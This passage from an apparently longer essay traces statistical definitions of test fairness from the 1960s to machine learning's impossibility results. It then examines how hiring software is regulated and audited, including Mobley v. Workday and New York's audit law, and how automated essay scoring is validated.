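| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The last row follows a proposal by Richard Darlington, who wanted colleges to decide openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit a minority applicant. The figures depend on the amount Cole chose.

It is fair by Cleary's definition to admit four or five minority applicants when about 31 could succeed. Cole's rule admits 16, with little drop in the share of selected applicants who would succeed. In the worst of her cases, moving from the employer's rule to hers lowered that share from 88% to 81%.

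### Why the definitions conflict

Darlington had shown in 1971 that these definitions are incompatible in ordinary circumstances. He expressed each one as the correlation that a fair test should have with group membership, under simplifying assumptions about how scores are distributed. Suppose that job performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test scores. Cleary's definition then requires test scores to have a correlation of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 with group membership. Thorndike's requires 0.2, and Cole's amounts to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If fairness means that scores are unrelated to group membership, the correlation must be 0.

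All four correlations agree only if the groups don't differ in performance. If the groups do differ, the first three agree only when the test predicts performance perfectly, and the fourth never agrees with them. Oddly, Cleary's definition lets a fair test's scores differ more between groups when the test predicts performance less well. If the test's correlation with performance were only 0.1, her definition could require a correlation of 2 between group and test score, which is impossible. Among the first three definitions, Darlington saw Thorndike's as a compromise between the other two, but he didn't expect it to satisfy anyone, since his colleagues were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions".

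The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* gives a real example. It is part of a 1989 report on an aptitude test that the United States Employment Service used to refer people to employers. In one study, 91 white and 45 Black carpenters took the test, and their supervisors rated their work. Among those who passed, 13% of the white carpenters and 38% of the Black carpenters did poor work, so the test overestimated the Black carpenters. But among the good workers, 15% of the white carpenters and 50% of the Black carpenters failed.

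These percentages come from the same eight numbers. The committee explained that a test can be fair in both ways only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same pattern of scores and performance. It also warned that the comparison assumes the supervisors' ratings were valid.

In 1973 Robert Linn described another definition, without endorsing it, in which the people selected from each group are equally likely to succeed. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick added conditions about failure. They paired Cole's condition with a requirement that people who would fail have the same chance of being rejected in every group, and Linn's with a requirement that rejected people be equally likely to have failed in every group. They dismissed both pairs as unworkable.

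### How the debate faded

Petersen and Novick's article appeared in March 1976 in an issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* entirely about fairness. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on definitions then seems to have stopped. In 2001, Cole and Michael Zieky looked back on that research and found "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness".

Several researchers concluded that the choice of definition depended on values. Hunter and Schmidt connected the definitions with ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. Petersen and Novick thought the definitions distracted people from deciding what society owed to the disadvantaged. They wanted institutions to put a value on each possible outcome and choose the policy with the highest expected total. That may well be a better way to frame the problem, but statisticians have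 no special authority to say how much a place for a disadvantaged applicant is worth.

The Association of Black Psychologists had called for a moratorium on standardized tests in 1969, and a formula for setting pass marks did not meet that demand. Cole and Zieky admitted that the public was mostly worried about the misuse of test results, and that their profession had generally not acted strongly against it.

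Many test researchers turned to a more manageable problem, the fairness of single questions. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a vocabulary question about the word "regatta" may be harder for poor children than for rich children who know just as many words. Test makers still use this method to identify questions they should review and perhaps remove. But they usually measure ability by the total test score, so they can miss a bias that affects every question equally.

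From 1981, the Employment Service practiced a version of fair selection by ranking applicants against others of their own ethnic group. The 1989 committee calculated that if the service referred the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score, it would refer only 4% of minority applicants. Ranking within groups raised this to 20% and lowered the correlation between scores and job performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. The committee also described a smaller adjustment that follows from Cole's idea. If *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores and *r* is the test's correlation with performance, the service would add *(1 − r²)m* points to each minority applicant's score, which is zero for a perfect test.

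The committee recommended that the service keep some kind of adjustment, but Congress banned the practice in 1991. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Thorndike's and Cole's definitions usually require different cut-offs for different groups, so American employers could no longer apply them directly.

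### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and some American courts use it in decisions about bail and sentencing. In "Machine Bias", published by the news organization ProPublica on 23 May 2016, Julia Angwin and colleagues called the software biased against Black people. They objected that, among defendants who did not reoffend, a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones received high scores. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores had predictive parity, meaning that high scores were correct at about the same rate for both groups. Both definitions of fairness had appeared in the earlier debate about testing. The journalists were using half of a definition that Petersen and Novick had considered in 1976, and the company was using Linn's definition from 1973.

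An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a score flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and each of two groups has 1,000 defendants. The *base rate*, the share who will reoffend, is 50% in Group A and 30% in Group B. In both groups, the score flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
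| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All flags, if 70% are right | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged by mistake | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 = about 13% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. It is more than twice as high in Group A as in Group B, although flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

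The same steps work for any numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the share of true cases that the score catches, and *v* the share of flags that are right. In a group of *N* people, the score correctly flags *bcN* of them. For every correct flag there are *(1 − v)/v* mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the *(1 − b)N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate, *f*:

*f = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c*

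If a score's flags are right equally often in two groups, and it catches the same share of true cases in each, but the groups' base rates differ, then their false positive rates must differ too, unless the score makes no mistaken flags or catches no true cases. A better score could bring Group A's false positive rate down to 13% while still catching 70% of its true cases. But then about 85% of the flags in Group A would be right, compared with 70% in Group B, and a judge would have reason to take a flag more seriously in Group A.

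*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), first posted in October 2016, showed that such criteria cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, had reached a similar result a month earlier. These findings showed that ProPublica's complaint and the company's reply could both be true, but they did not establish which kind of fairness a court should prefer.

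### Matching the old definitions with the new

Hutchinson and Mitchell compared definitions of fairness in testing with those in machine learning. The table is based mainly on their comparison, with the last two rows added.

| Testing | Machine learning | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Guion (1966): people equally likely to succeed are equally likely to get the job | Individual fairness: similar people get similar decisions | Near |
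| Cleary (1966): no consistent errors of prediction for any group | Sufficiency: people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whatever their group | Near |
| Einhorn and Bass (1971): equal risk at the pass mark | Sufficiency | Near |
| Thorndike (1971): selection in proportion to success | No established equivalent | None |
| Darlington (1971): no correlation between score and group | Independence, or demographic parity: the score does not depend on group | Near |
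| Cole (1972): people who would succeed have equal chances of selection | Equality of opportunity | Exact |
| Linn (1973): people selected are equally likely to succeed | Predictive parity | Exact |
| Petersen and Novick (1976): Cole's condition and its counterpart for people who would fail | Separation, or equalized odds | Exact |
| Petersen and Novick (1976): Linn's condition and its counterpart for people rejected | Sufficiency, for yes-or-no decisions | Exact |
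| Darlington (1971): the definitions conflict | Impossibility results of 2016 | Near |
| No equivalent | Counterfactual fairness: the decision would be the same if the person had belonged to another group | New |

Most of the near matches differ because Cleary and Darlington used averages and correlations, whereas the machine learning definitions concern whole distributions. The two versions coincide if scores and outcomes follow a bell curve. Independence also resembles the American four-fifths rule for hiring, which compares groups' selection rates.

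The impossibility results are a near match because Darlington had found the same exceptions, perfect prediction and groups that don't differ. But he relied on assumptions about distributions, while the formula for false positives requires only counts. A machine learning researcher who adopted the older work unchanged would also have repeated a mistake. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick were wrong to argue in 1976 that their extension of Cole's condition could hold only if the groups had equal base rates.

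### Credit, and the cost of the delay

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a definition that Cole had published more than 40 years earlier under nearly the same name. The basic ideas were not hard to follow, and Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, had explained four of the definitions in nontechnical language. The 2016 proposal looks like a better example of Mussgnug's "moral Columbusing" than the work of Jacobs and Wallach, who cited their sources throughout.

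The charge is only partly fair. The criminal justice debate had some links with testing. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), an earlier version of Chouldechova's paper, cites a study of "predictive bias" in risk scores, a term that test researchers use for the errors Cleary looked for. Economists studying pay had also come across the same pair of ideas. Some asked whether equally qualified men and women earned the same, and others whether men and women on the same pay were equally qualified. Several fields probably arrived at the same definitions because anyone who counts correct and mistaken decisions by group will eventually think of them. In January 2019, Hutchinson and Mitchell, who work in machine learning themselves, gave the testing researchers detailed credit at the field's main conference on fairness.

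It is hard to show that the delay harmed any defendant. Someone who had read the 1989 report would have known that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute could both be right, which might have shortened the argument by a few months. But testing experts could not have told a court which definition to use. The committee described Cleary's definition as the most widely accepted, at least as a minimum requirement. That requirement alone would have given the makers of COMPAS a good answer to ProPublica. But the committee also thought it unfair for a weak test's mistakes to fall mainly on groups that already suffered from discrimination, which supports ProPublica's side.

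The more serious loss was probably Thorndike's warning in 1971 that the discussion had assumed the measure of success was "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased". Apart from independence, which does not use outcomes, the group definitions in the table compare scores with an outcome that someone has recorded. For risk scores, that outcome is often a new arrest. In the example above, suppose 100 of the 500 people in Group A who "reoffended" had done things for which the police would not have arrested anyone in Group B. A company could then equalize any of the error rates and still treat those 100 people unfairly. Using medical bills to measure illness has the same fault, and switching between these outcome-based definitions does not fix it.

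### What machine learning added

Test researchers were mostly limited to changing the questions, the weights or the pass marks. Machine learning researchers have developed ways to build a definition of fairness into a model while it learns. A developer can penalize the model during training whenever its error rates differ between groups. She can also train a second model to guess a person's group from the first model's output, and adjust the first model until the guesses fail. These methods are an advance, but she still has to choose the definition. Developers also commonly set a separate cut-off for each group after training. This is essentially what Thorndike and Cole proposed, and it falls under the American ban if the model is an employment test.

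Causal definitions go further than most of the older work. A lender using counterfactual fairness would ask whether it would still have refused a woman's loan if she had been a man, allowing for how that would have changed her career and income. The answer depends on a theory of how sex affects career and income, which people can dispute. Darlington had also reasoned about causes, treating ability as a cause of test scores. But Hunter and Schmidt objected that researchers usually have only a stand-in for ability, such as later grades, and that a student's grades at 22 can't have caused her entrance score at 18.

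Researchers have also improved auditing, or checking a system for unfair results. A bank may approve the same share of men as women, and the same share of Black as white applicants, and still reject most Black women. In 2018, Michael Kearns and colleagues developed methods for searching very large numbers of these overlapping groups. In a study of effects over time, Lydia Liu and colleagues showed the same year that a lender who equalizes approval rates can harm the group it means to help, because borrowers who can't repay end up with worse credit records.

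### Psychometricians on the overlap

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and other mental traits, have begun to respond. *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML* (2026), an article in the journal *Psychometrika*, recommends that test researchers learn the new methods for reducing bias. It also criticizes Hutchinson and Mitchell for comparing the fields only at the last stage, when people use scores to make decisions. By then a test may already have measured different things in different people. On this view, machine learning researchers adopted the part of test fairness that most resembled their own work and missed the part about constructs, the traits a test is meant to measure.

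Researchers do not fully agree on which definitions in testing match those in machine learning. The *Psychometrika* article equates Thorndike's definition with calibration, whereas Hutchinson and Mitchell found no established equivalent. They use "calibration" for a stricter condition, that among people with a predicted risk of 70%, for example, 70% in each group go on to have the outcome. Theorists are also still correcting older results about how fair measurement relates to fair selection. Heesen and Romeijn (2023) corrected and generalized findings from 2008 in *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited*.

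Some of the neglected methods are now reaching machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent there to differential item functioning, but Suk and Han adapted the technique to algorithms in 2024. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* applies the same idea to software for psychological assessment. A program that gives men higher extraversion scores than equally extraverted women is biased, regardless of how the scores are used.

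The *Psychometrika* article gives an example of unfairness that comparisons between groups could miss. The SAT used to deduct a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, to discourage guessing. A cautious student would leave a question blank where an equally able but bolder one would guess, so their scores could differ. Unless the SAT was supposed to measure boldness, this was unfair to the cautious student, even if every ethnic group had the same proportion of cautious students and the scores predicted everyone's grades equally well. The test's owners dropped the penalty in 2016, partly because they recognized that students from disadvantaged backgrounds were less willing to guess.

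## Software that scores job applicants

Psychologists were testing job applicants long before AI did, and in the 1970s the American government turned many of their methods into regulations. Hiring is a good test of the inheritance view because anyone can look up the norms a developer would inherit.

### The rules for employment tests

Duke Power, an electricity company, required job applicants to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with how well people did the work, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate. Lawyers call discrimination *disparate impact* when a rule treats everyone alike but falls more heavily on one group.

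*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes how a disparate-impact case now proceeds under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

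In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how an employer can prove that a test is related to the job. The employer can show that people with higher scores do the work better (criterion-related validity). It can show that the test contains a fair sample of the work, as a typing test does for a typist (content validity). Or it can show that the test measures some trait, such as patience, and that the trait matters in the job (construct validity).

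The agencies use the four-fifths rule to decide whether a test has an adverse impact. They divide each group's selection rate by the rate of the most successful group, and generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to load lorries, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women pass a lifting test. The ratio is 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67, so the test fails the rule. The employer may keep using the test if it shows that loaders have to lift that much.

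If the employer tosses a coin for each applicant instead, about half of each group will pass. The ratio between the groups' pass rates will therefore be close to 1, although a coin toss measures nothing about the applicants.

| Method | Men passing | Women passing | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting test | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | Passes |
| Lifting test for half the applicants, coin toss for the rest | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | Passes |

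The employer in the last row made the test worse and now passes. Random error generally pushes the ratio towards 1, so an unreliable test can look fairer than a reliable one. In small groups, chance can also make a fair test fail. With only 20 men and 20 women, selecting applicants by coin toss would fail the rule about 46% of the time. Under the Guidelines, the agencies are therefore also meant to consider statistical significance.

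The Guidelines do not require a validity study if a test has no adverse impact, so an American employer can legally use such a test even if it predicts job performance no better than chance. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), whose members design and study such tests, sets a stricter standard. The fifth edition of its principles for validating selection procedures, published in 2018, calls for evidence of validity whether or not the groups' results differ.

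In January 2023 the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) added guidance on assessments that use AI. It recommends that scores be fair, clearly related to the job, predictive of later performance and similar when a person is assessed again, and that developers document how they built and scored the assessment. Test designers in 1978 would have been familiar with all of these recommendations. SIOP seems to have regarded AI as another way of testing people, as the inheritance view recommends.

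### The government turns against its own guidelines

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unlawful. It argued that employers who fear a lawsuit over their results will start making decisions by race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which refused to use the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the city's refusal was itself discrimination. The Office also objected to the amount of paperwork, since the Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity.

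The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, at least for a small firm. But the opinion goes much further. It treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related" and would hold an employer liable only for irrational or arbitrary ones. Mussgnug's argument is mainly about who owes whom a justification, and the government would largely shift that burden from the employer to the applicant. The Guidelines require an employer whose software rejects far more women than men to show that the scores are job-related. Under the opinion, the employer needs only a rational business purpose, and a rejected woman has to prove that the software caused the difference and that an equally effective alternative was available.

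The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to publish its repeal of the Guidelines in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. Title VII still covers disparate impact, and private individuals and states can still sue. According to the same article, employers would mostly lose an officially recognized way to defend their tests, and courts may still find the old validation principles persuasive.

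Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that hiring software should be judged under the Civil Rights Act like any other screening method, by asking "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Her successors are dismantling the policy she defends. Employers have their own reason to validate a test even if the government stops requiring it, because without validation they won't know whether the test works.

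### Two personality tests that changed their minds

Some companies sell software that estimates an applicant's personality from a résumé or a social media profile. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested two such products, Humantic AI and Crystal, in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction in AI Hiring*. The team, which included computer scientists, a journalist and an industrial psychologist, collected résumés and profiles from volunteers. They submitted the material more than once, changed details unrelated to personality, and compared the scores.

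The team ran an ordinary reliability test, checking whether scores stayed the same when an applicant's personality hadn't changed. Crystal frequently gave different scores to the same résumé depending on whether the team submitted it as a PDF or as plain text. Humantic AI persistently linked applicants to other data, often incorrectly, so a score could partly describe someone else. The team concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test.

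The audit needed no access to the companies' models and no information about how well anyone did a job. This made it practical for outsiders but limited what they could find. Even perfectly consistent scores would not have shown that the products measured personality, or that personality mattered in the jobs concerned. The findings apply only to the versions the team tested, and a vendor can change its software at any time.

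*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026) describes a problem that would remain even if the product were perfectly stable. Suppose a company wants to know how committed its employees are to their work, so it trains a model to predict their questionnaire answers from their emails. This is another case of predictive reframing. The model inherits the questionnaire's faults, although it seems more objective because it uses behaviour. The company also reads everyone's emails to approximate answers it could get from a ten-minute questionnaire.

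The paper also argues that such surveillance can spoil the measurement. Employees who know that software is reading their messages may write more cheerfully or move their real conversations elsewhere. An applicant who hears that a program gives higher scores for certain words can add them to her résumé. The paper therefore treats permission to collect the data and evidence that the score is valid as separate requirements that can affect each other. Phone records in Togo raise some of the same questions, though a person who doesn't know that an employer's software exists has less to gain from guessing what it rewards.

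### An audit for AI in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to automated tools that employers use to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias no more than a year before the employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

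The auditor calculates selection rates and the same kind of ratio as in the four-fifths rule, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it, though the result might help someone sue under other laws.

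The city adopted the Guidelines' calculation but not the requirement that normally follows a bad result, to show that the test is related to the job. The audit would not detect the coin toss, and the random changes that Rhea and colleagues found might improve a product's ratio. The audit also leaves out age and disability.

Using the median can also hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose software scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio will be a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. An experienced test specialist would probably have asked what cutoff the employer planned to use before calculating anything.

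Few employers seem to have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software matters enough to a decision for the law to cover it. An employer that gets a poor audit result can also ask its lawyers whether the law covers the tool.

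The city has not pressed companies very hard to comply. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but the penalty has little effect if the city doesn't look for violations. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. His auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

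These failures don't prove that every law written for AI will fail. The publication requirement gave applicants a right they didn't have under the old rules. A version of the law that also required evidence of job-relatedness, and left employers less room to exempt themselves, would be much better, and it would look a lot like the Uniform Guidelines with compulsory publication.

### Brussels and London

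The European Union's AI Act covers AI in general but sets stricter duties for uses it classifies as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. Makers of such software must manage risks, check their data for bias, document how the system works, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. They must also examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This last requirement comes close to what Jacobs and Wallach asked for, and a conscientious company could hardly meet it without thinking about the constructs its data are meant to measure.

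Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A separate ban on most software that infers people's emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

The Act is too general for this purpose, because "accuracy" has to cover a system that reads visas as well as one that ranks accountants. A hiring company might show that its model agrees with past recruiters' ratings 90% of the time and call this accuracy. An industrial psychologist would want to know whether those recruiters judged applicants well. Technical standards could fill this gap, but the people writing them would need to consult those who already know how to validate a hiring test.

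Britain has no general statute on AI and leaves existing regulators to apply existing law. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer whose selection method puts a protected group at a disadvantage must show that the method is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. The same rule applies to an algorithm, an interview or a handwriting test. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several makers of recruitment software and reported in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from details such as their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations.

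This shows that a regulator can find serious faults in AI without a law about AI. But this one regulates personal data, and whether a test predicts good work is mostly outside its remit. Hiring is hard to regulate sector by sector because every sector does it. A hospital's drugs and a bank's loans each have a regulator with the relevant expertise, but no such regulator covers the test that both employers use to choose receptionists.

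Legislators can also mention AI simply to confirm that the old rules apply. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Although this law is about AI, it expresses the inheritance view.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most closely watched test of older discrimination law is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use to manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he is suing the company for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replies that it only supplies software and that its customers choose whom to hire.

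In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claim against Workday to proceed, but she did not decide that Workday had discriminated against anyone. According to the employment law blog Law and the Workplace (2024), she found it plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage". If they did, Workday acted as their agent, and the discrimination laws cover agents. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes her warning that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

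In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim against Workday. She said the critical issue was whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. HR Dive (2026) reported that in March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not address that law, so its argument against disparate impact doesn't directly affect these claims.

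More than 15,000 people have joined the case against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group and to reject further class claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday says those claims could cover millions of applicants. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It says that customers switch on and configure the disputed features separately, and that two different companies built those features using different data. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

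The last argument is weaker than it sounds. Most applications to most employers end in rejection or silence, so many applicants would tell the same story whether the tool was biased or fair. Detecting a bias would require comparing the rates at which older and younger applicants got through. But according to Workday, the applicants' own expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained contain no ages.

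Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its tools to use or identify characteristics such as race and age. This may well be true, but it isn't enough to prevent discrimination. The hospital score didn't use race either. A résumé that lists a degree from 1985 gives a fair idea of the applicant's age, even if the form doesn't ask for it.

Workday has some results from its own bias tests, but in June 2026 the judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. So the old law has a demanding standard, but applicants have trouble getting the evidence they need to use it. New York's law requires employers to publish evidence, but it sets no standard for that evidence and leaves out age, the main subject of the Workday case. Hiring seems to need both a standard and a right to see the results. Only the right to see results has much to do with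 the arrival of AI, and even that could have helped with paper tests long ago.

### Whom the norms bind

A hiring test may have to meet a profession's standards, but the engineer who builds it may not belong to that profession. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, considers this a serious obstacle. He was responding to the many lists of AI principles modelled on medical ethics, and he argues that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

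- Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and have a duty to put patients' interests first. Developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
- Medicine has a long history in which doctors have worked out what good practice requires. AI developers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable tradition.
- Medicine has tried and tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and professional boards.
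- A negligent doctor can lose her licence. A negligent developer usually faces no professional penalty.

Mittelstadt recommends that governments consider licensing the developers of high-risk AI. He also wants ethicists to focus more on companies and less on the conscience of individual engineers.

Tractenberg, a statistician at Georgetown University, argues in *What is "ethical AI"?* that AI arises from computing and statistics, both of which already have ethical codes. The American Statistical Association's 2022 guidelines cover anyone who engages in statistical practice, whatever their job title or degree, and define that practice to include "model or algorithm development and deployment". The Association for Computing Machinery's 2018 code is meant for everyone who uses computing in an impactful way. She thinks these two codes and the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on human rights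 and machine learning, are together enough to define ethical AI. She considers the newer AI codes neither comprehensive nor based on consensus, and not very different from the professional ones.

She shows that the codes claim authority over AI developers, but she cites Mittelstadt only in passing and doesn't really answer his doubt that developers have reason to obey. An association can announce that its code covers a programmer who has never heard of it, but its harshest penalty is expulsion, and it can't expel someone who never joined. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Those who had seen the ACM code answered no differently from those who had not. Reading a code once is a poor substitute for years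 in a profession, so the experiment supports Mittelstadt's point about tradition as much as it counts against codes.

Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine makes AI look more exceptional than it is. Industrial psychologists have a long tradition and proven methods, but they usually work for the employer, whose interests can conflict with the applicant's. SIOP has no power to stop a company from selling a worthless test. Workplace testing therefore lacks at least part of what Mittelstadt admires in medicine, but it still developed demanding norms, and the threat of lawsuits probably helped a great deal.

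Tractenberg's approach has a different kind of gap. A developer who followed the codes of computing and statistics would report errors honestly, look for possible harm and evaluate the system thoroughly. Those are valuable habits, but she would still need the methods of employment testing to know what evidence would show that a score predicts good work as a receptionist. One clause of the computing code does direct her to those methods, by requiring professionals to "know, respect, and apply existing rules pertaining to professional work". Read generously, this clause supports the inheritance view. Gotterbarn's proposal to rely on the software profession's own code would be more useful to applicants if the profession took that clause seriously.

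Judge Lin's 2024 ruling avoids the question of professional membership by focusing on the function that employers had allegedly handed over. It made no difference whether the software's developers thought of themselves as psychologists, statisticians or engineers, so a company has a reason to learn the norms of hiring however its engineers see their profession. The ruling binds the company more directly than the individual, which fits Mittelstadt's advice. But the duty it creates is only the legal one not to discriminate without a good enough reason. A vendor whose product treated every group equally but predicted nothing would face little risk in court. Only the profession's standards, or a customer who insisted on them, would stop the sale.

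## Machine scoring and learning analytics in education

Engineers who build hiring software may know nothing about employment testing. In education, by contrast, testing organizations adopted machine scoring themselves and fitted it into their existing procedures, while other developers built learning analytics as a separate field. If Mussgnug is right that developers neglect an established field's norms because they work apart from it, machine scoring should be much better validated than learning analytics.

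### How a computer learns to mark an essay

In 1966 the American psychologist Ellis Page published an article on the "imminence" of grading essays by computer. He used "trins" for the qualities a human marker cares about, such as fluency, and "proxes" for things a computer could count in their place, such as words or commas. Page thus separated the construct from its operationalization more than half a century before Jacobs and Wallach recommended that computer scientists do so.

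Texas uses a scoring engine for the written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the process for an essay goes roughly like this:

1. Two people mark each essay in a sample. Each gives up to three points for ideas and up to two for conventions such as spelling and grammar. The student's score is the total from both markers, out of ten.
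2. A program converts each essay into features that describe its spelling, grammar, sentence variety and meaning, among other things.
3. One model learns to predict the first marker's scores from these features, and another learns to predict the second marker's. The engine combines their predictions.
4. The developers compare the engine's scores with human scores on essays they held back from training.
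5. The engine scores the rest of the state's essays and passes about a quarter of them to people, whose scores replace its own. It picks some of these at random, and others because the writing is unusual or because its own score is likely to be wrong.

In spring 2024, people in Texas set 28% of the scores for about 9.7 million essays and short answers, and the rest came from an automated scoring engine. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state expected to save $15 million to $20 million a year on human markers.

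This is another case of predictive reframing, with the human scores as the reference measurement. A school wants to know how well a student writes, but the scoring engine predicts the scores two human markers would have given her.

### The testing profession's rules

American testers have had a common set of rules since the 1950s. Three organizations of psychologists and education researchers jointly publish the current edition, the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. It calls for test makers to provide evidence that scores are reliable, fair and valid for each intended use, and to publish technical manuals. One standard on scoring by algorithm requires them to document what answers at each score level look like and to give both theoretical and empirical grounds for using the algorithm.

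NCME's *Testing Standards* lists the growing role of technology among the five areas that received particular attention in the 2014 edition, which predates the language models that can now mark essays. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) names the people chosen to revise that edition. They had not finished in 2026, when AERA and NCME invited their members to hear about major changes to the chapters on running tests, which cover scoring.

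In 2012 three researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company that runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, set out more specific rules for machine scoring. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, ask for five kinds of evidence:

- The engine's abilities suit the purpose of the test.
- Its scores agree with human scores.
- Its scores are related as expected to independent measures.
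- It works across different questions and versions of the test.
- Its effects on test takers, including particular groups of them, are acceptable.

The framework is best known for its numerical thresholds, most of which concern agreement. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023) summarize them in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*. The engine's agreement with human markers should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human markers. The average engine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

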